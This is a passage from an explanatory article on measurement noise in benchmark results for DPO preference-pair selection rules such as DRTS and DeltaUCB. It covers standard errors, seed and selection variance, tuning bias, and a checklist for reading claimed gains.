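| DeltaUCB selection and training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The IFEval standard deviations of 1.1 with one seed and 0.6 with five are compatible with the same underlying variation, even though it looks odd that one seed gave the larger figure. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value could easily be half the estimate or more than twice it.

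On TruthfulQA, training again on the same pairs reproduced the score almost exactly, but selecting new pairs by the same rule changed it by about a point. Someone who wants to download a finished dataset needs to consider only the variation between training runs, while someone evaluating the rule that built it also needs to consider the variation between selections of pairs.

A complete repeat would vary more than even the last two rows show. To save computation, Melikidze and colleagues kept the 30 models' answers and the judge's ratings fixed. The models wrote those answers with random sampling, so generating them again would produce different text and give the rules different pairs to choose from.

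### The limited number of questions

In 2024, most papers reported benchmark scores without a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard formulas that other sciences use to calculate one. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole population.

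If each question is simply passed or failed, a model with score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the starting model's 71.3% on IFEval's 541 prompts, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.713 \times 0.287}{541}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, almost 4 points either way.

A comparison of two models on the same prompts can be more precise, because a prompt that both pass or both fail adds nothing to the difference. Let *c* be the share of prompts whose verdict changes after DPO, and *d* the score change. Each prompt contributes +1, 0 or −1, so the standard error of the change is

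$$\sqrt{\frac{c - d^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the verdict changes on 15% of the prompts, or 81 in all. If the model newly passes 47 of them and newly fails 34, its score rises by about 2.5 points. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the gain is 1.5 standard errors. If DPO made no real difference, a change at least this large in either direction would still occur about 13% of the time.

The answer depends on the assumption that 15% of verdicts changed. If only 5% changed, the standard error would be about 1.0 points, and the same gain would be 2.6 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For IFEval this would be 1.9 points, which corresponds to about 20% of verdicts changing. A model before and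 after DPO may agree with itself more often than two separate models do, so 15% is plausible, but only the results for each prompt would show the actual figure.

The next table applies Wang's rule to all four benchmarks. The last column shows 2.8 standard errors, which by Miller's formula is the smallest gain that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

| Benchmark | Questions | Starting score | Standard error | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection |
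|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 75.8% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| IFEval | 541 | 71.3% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 46.8% | up to 1.7 | up to 4.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 8.3% | up to 1.0 | up to 2.7 |

TruthfulQA's MC2 and AlpacaEval 2 give partial credit on each question, so the pass-or-fail formula gives only an upper limit on their standard error. On AlpacaEval 2, this limit rises with the score and is about 1.7 points for a model that wins a third of its comparisons.

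Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where the aim is to detect a 3-point difference. IFEval has about half as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gain, it would need about 1,900 prompts, even if only 15% of verdicts changed. Scoring by instruction gives a smaller calculated margin of error because it counts 834 instructions, but instructions in the same prompt aren't independent, and Miller's correction for grouped questions would usually widen the margin again.

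All of these figures cover only the chance variation in which questions were sampled. They don't cover errors from sampling the wrong population of questions. TruthfulQA's questions in particular were far from a random sample, because Lin and colleagues aimed them at GPT-3's weaknesses.

### Why more seeds don't solve the problem

Every repeated run uses the same benchmark questions, so the variation between seeds doesn't measure how much the score depends on those questions. Wang criticises papers that use this variation as their only measure of noise. In an extreme case, TruthfulQA scores had a standard deviation of 0.0 over five runs with one seed, but the standard error from the choice of questions could be as large as 1.7 points.

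The error from using a limited number of questions does not include all the variation that training can cause, so both need measuring. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the limited number of questions were the only source of error, 5% of these pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on NQ, a question-answering test, and fewer did on HellaSwag.

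For one DRTS run on IFEval, the selection noise and the question error are each about 1.7 points. If they were independent, their combined error would be √(1.7² + 1.7²), or about 2.4 points, and a gain of 2.5 points would be only about one standard error. The true total is probably a little lower, because both figures include any randomness in how the model words its answers.

Averaging several answers to each question can remove much of the randomness that comes from sampling them. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. With paired results and averaged answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging won't help with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because the model doesn't write any answers.

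### What does a threshold of 0.8 points cover?

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of at least 0.8 points as significant on these benchmarks. This threshold is reasonable for the mean of the four scores when two runs differ only in their training seed. That mean has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and 95% of such differences should be smaller than 0.8.

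The same calculation for IFEval alone gives 1.7 points, or 4.7 if each run also selects its own pairs and the selection noise is as large as it was for DRTS. Random beat UltraFeedback's rule by 2.9 points on IFEval, which is more than three times the published threshold, but two runs of a single rule could differ by as much.

The threshold also does not include the question error. That error is up to about 0.8 points for the mean of the four benchmarks, so a difference that just reaches the threshold could be only one standard error.

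*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports training noise more openly, giving results over three seeds with mean gains 9.8 to 15.2 times their standard deviation. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on a lucky seed, though three runs give an even rougher estimate of the standard deviation than five. The ratio again leaves out sampling error from the benchmark questions.

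The same paper corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons, which few of the studies discussed here do. Nine selection rules, four sets of prompts and four benchmarks give 144 score changes. If none of the rules had an effect, about seven changes would still pass a test at the 5% level.

### Which benchmarks can separate the datasets?

A benchmark is most useful for choosing between datasets if their scores differ by much more than the noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this for pre-training in *Signal and Noise*. They defined the signal as the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, and the noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training). They divided both by the average score to compare benchmarks with different scales.

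A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often a ranking of datasets based on small models held for a larger one. At 1 billion parameters, GSM8K's ratio was only 1.2.

That figure doesn't carry over to DPO on a much stronger model, but the ActiveUltraFeedback results allow a similar calculation. Dividing the spread of the ten datasets' scores by the standard deviation of the repeated DRTS runs gives 42 for AlpacaEval 2, 14 for TruthfulQA, 4.9 for GSM8K and 3.9 for IFEval. If all ten datasets were equally good, chance alone would produce a ratio of about 3.1. IFEval's ratio is only slightly higher, although using the less noisy DeltaUCB runs instead would raise it to 7.3. Many of the differences between rules on IFEval may therefore be noise.

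Heineman and colleagues also found that variation between late checkpoints was a good substitute for variation between seeds, and took much less compute to measure. A team with only one DPO run could estimate the noise by scoring several of the run's last checkpoints. This works only if the scores have levelled off, because otherwise the estimate would include real progress.

### Do the headline gains hold up when repeated?

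The next table compares the headline score changes in ActiveUltraFeedback with the averages over five runs. For UltraFeedback's original pairs, the five runs repeat only the training.

| Dataset and result | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS, headline | +5.5 | +5.0 | +14.3 | +25.9 | +12.7 |
| DRTS, five-run average | +5.7 | +2.5 | +13.2 | +24.6 | +11.4 |
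| DeltaUCB, headline | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 | +12.0 |
| DeltaUCB, five-run average | +5.8 | +1.7 | +10.3 | +23.0 | +10.1 |
| UltraFeedback's original pairs, headline | +3.9 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| UltraFeedback's original pairs, five-run average | +3.9 | +2.0 | +5.6 | +2.8 | +3.5 |

The five-run averages for the original pairs nearly matched the headline results. For both active rules, the gains were smaller than the headline gains on every benchmark except GSM8K. Another DRTS result, from the comparison with smaller pools of models, had a mean gain of 11.2, which is much closer to the five-run average than to the headline result.

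One likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues kept the best-performing of 12 possible combinations of settings, judged after DPO, for each of DRTS, DeltaUCB and the three other rules that rely on predicted ratings. If all 12 were equally good and the mean score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best would still score about 1.0 point above the true average by luck. If the headline figures come from these winning runs, this luck could explain most of the 1.3-point drop for DRTS and about half of the 1.9-point drop for DeltaUCB.

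Choosing the best of 12 settings probably doesn't fully explain DeltaUCB's headline gain on TruthfulQA. That gain is almost five standard deviations above the average of its five repeat runs, whereas the best of 12 equally good settings would typically be only 1.6 above. The repeats may have understated the true variation, or the main run may have differed from them in some other way.

The search over these settings gave the active rules an advantage over Random, MaxMin, UltraFeedback's rule and DeltaQwen, which do not have them.

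Running the winning settings again with new seeds corrects for a lucky run, but not for settings that happen to suit the benchmark's questions. To avoid that, researchers could choose the settings on one half of the benchmark and report the score on the other. For IFEval, this would raise the standard error from 1.9 points to about 2.8, so choosing the settings on a separate test, such as IFBench, would be better.

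### Which conclusions survive?

The gains over random pairs are large enough to count. Averaged over five runs, DRTS still beats Random by 7.6 points on TruthfulQA and 16.9 on AlpacaEval 2, and DeltaUCB beats it by 4.7 and 15.3. DeltaUCB's lead on TruthfulQA is the least certain of these, at a little over two standard errors. Tuning can't explain the overall gains, because InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB had the same 12 combinations of settings to choose from and still did worse than Random.

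The DRTS and DeltaUCB rules show no advantage over Random on IFEval, where DRTS gained an average of 2.5 points and DeltaUCB 1.7, while the single Random run gained 2.8. On GSM8K, both rules lead Random by a little over 3 points, about two standard errors.

The order among the four leading rules is much less certain. In the headline results, DeltaUCB is 0.9 points ahead of MaxMin on the mean of the four benchmarks, but averaged over five runs it is 1.0 behind. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS is ahead of DeltaQwen, 8.3 points to 7.7, but its five-run average is 7.1. MaxMin and DeltaQwen have one run each in these comparisons, so their figures could also change with more runs.

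Results on the other sets of prompts point the same way. The table gives the mean gains over the four benchmarks.

| Rule | UltraFeedback prompts | Skywork prompts | UltraFeedback and Skywork | Tulu 3 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +13.7 | +14.9 | +14.5 | +12.4 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +10.1 | +8.8 | +10.7 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +9.5 | +10.5 | +11.4 |
| MaxMin | +11.1 | +10.8 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
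| Random | +4.6 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +5.2 |

All four rules beat Random by at least 4.7 points on every set of prompts. But MaxMin, which scored lowest of the four on UltraFeedback's prompts, beat both DRTS and DeltaUCB on the other three sets. DRTS and DeltaUCB need far fewer ratings than MaxMin, which is a good reason to use them even if they aren't more effective.

Small differences can also count if they recur. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on IFEval by only 0.8 points for the Llama model, roughly half a standard error, but it was ahead on all eight starting models that Djuhera and colleagues tried. If each comparison were a coin toss, UltraMix would win all eight once in 256 tries, or all six once in 64 if we leave out the two models used to develop the mixture. The evidence is weaker than these odds imply, because all the models answered the same 541 prompts and the researchers had adjusted the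 mixture to raise this score.

### Random pairs can be hard to beat

The large advantage over random pairs may not extend to other kinds of DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them. The active method selected the prompts on which the model was least certain, and then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward, the model's estimate of quality.

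Selecting pairs this way gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. All the answers to a prompt came from one model, so even the widest gap may have reflected only a small difference in quality. ActiveUltraFeedback used a pool of models ranging from very weak to very strong, so this result doesn't contradict it. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method, and they took their gaps from the model itself rather than from a judge.

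Their experiment also shows how misleading a single run can be. They trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, to avoid harmful answers, with a safety model called Beaver as the judge. With random pairs, Gemma's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because accuracy collapsed in only a few runs. With active selection, the average change was 0.1 points and the standard deviation 0.4. Comparing one run of each method could therefore have shown either a large difference or none. When results split like this, the average isn't close to the result of any run, so researchers should publish each score.

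### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

1. How many questions does the benchmark have? As a rough guide, a gain of less than 4 points on IFEval, or 2.5 on GSM8K, could come from the choice of questions alone.
2. Did the researchers publish the result for each question? If so, a paired comparison can show whether a smaller gain is real.
3. What did they repeat? New training seeds test a finished dataset, but a claim about how to build one needs new pairs as well, and ideally new answers and ratings.
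4. Is the figure an average or a single run? Where both exist, use the average.
5. Which scores did they use to choose the settings, and did the method they compare against get as many tries?
6. How many datasets, settings and benchmarks did they compare in total?
7. Does the gain recur with other prompts and another starting model?
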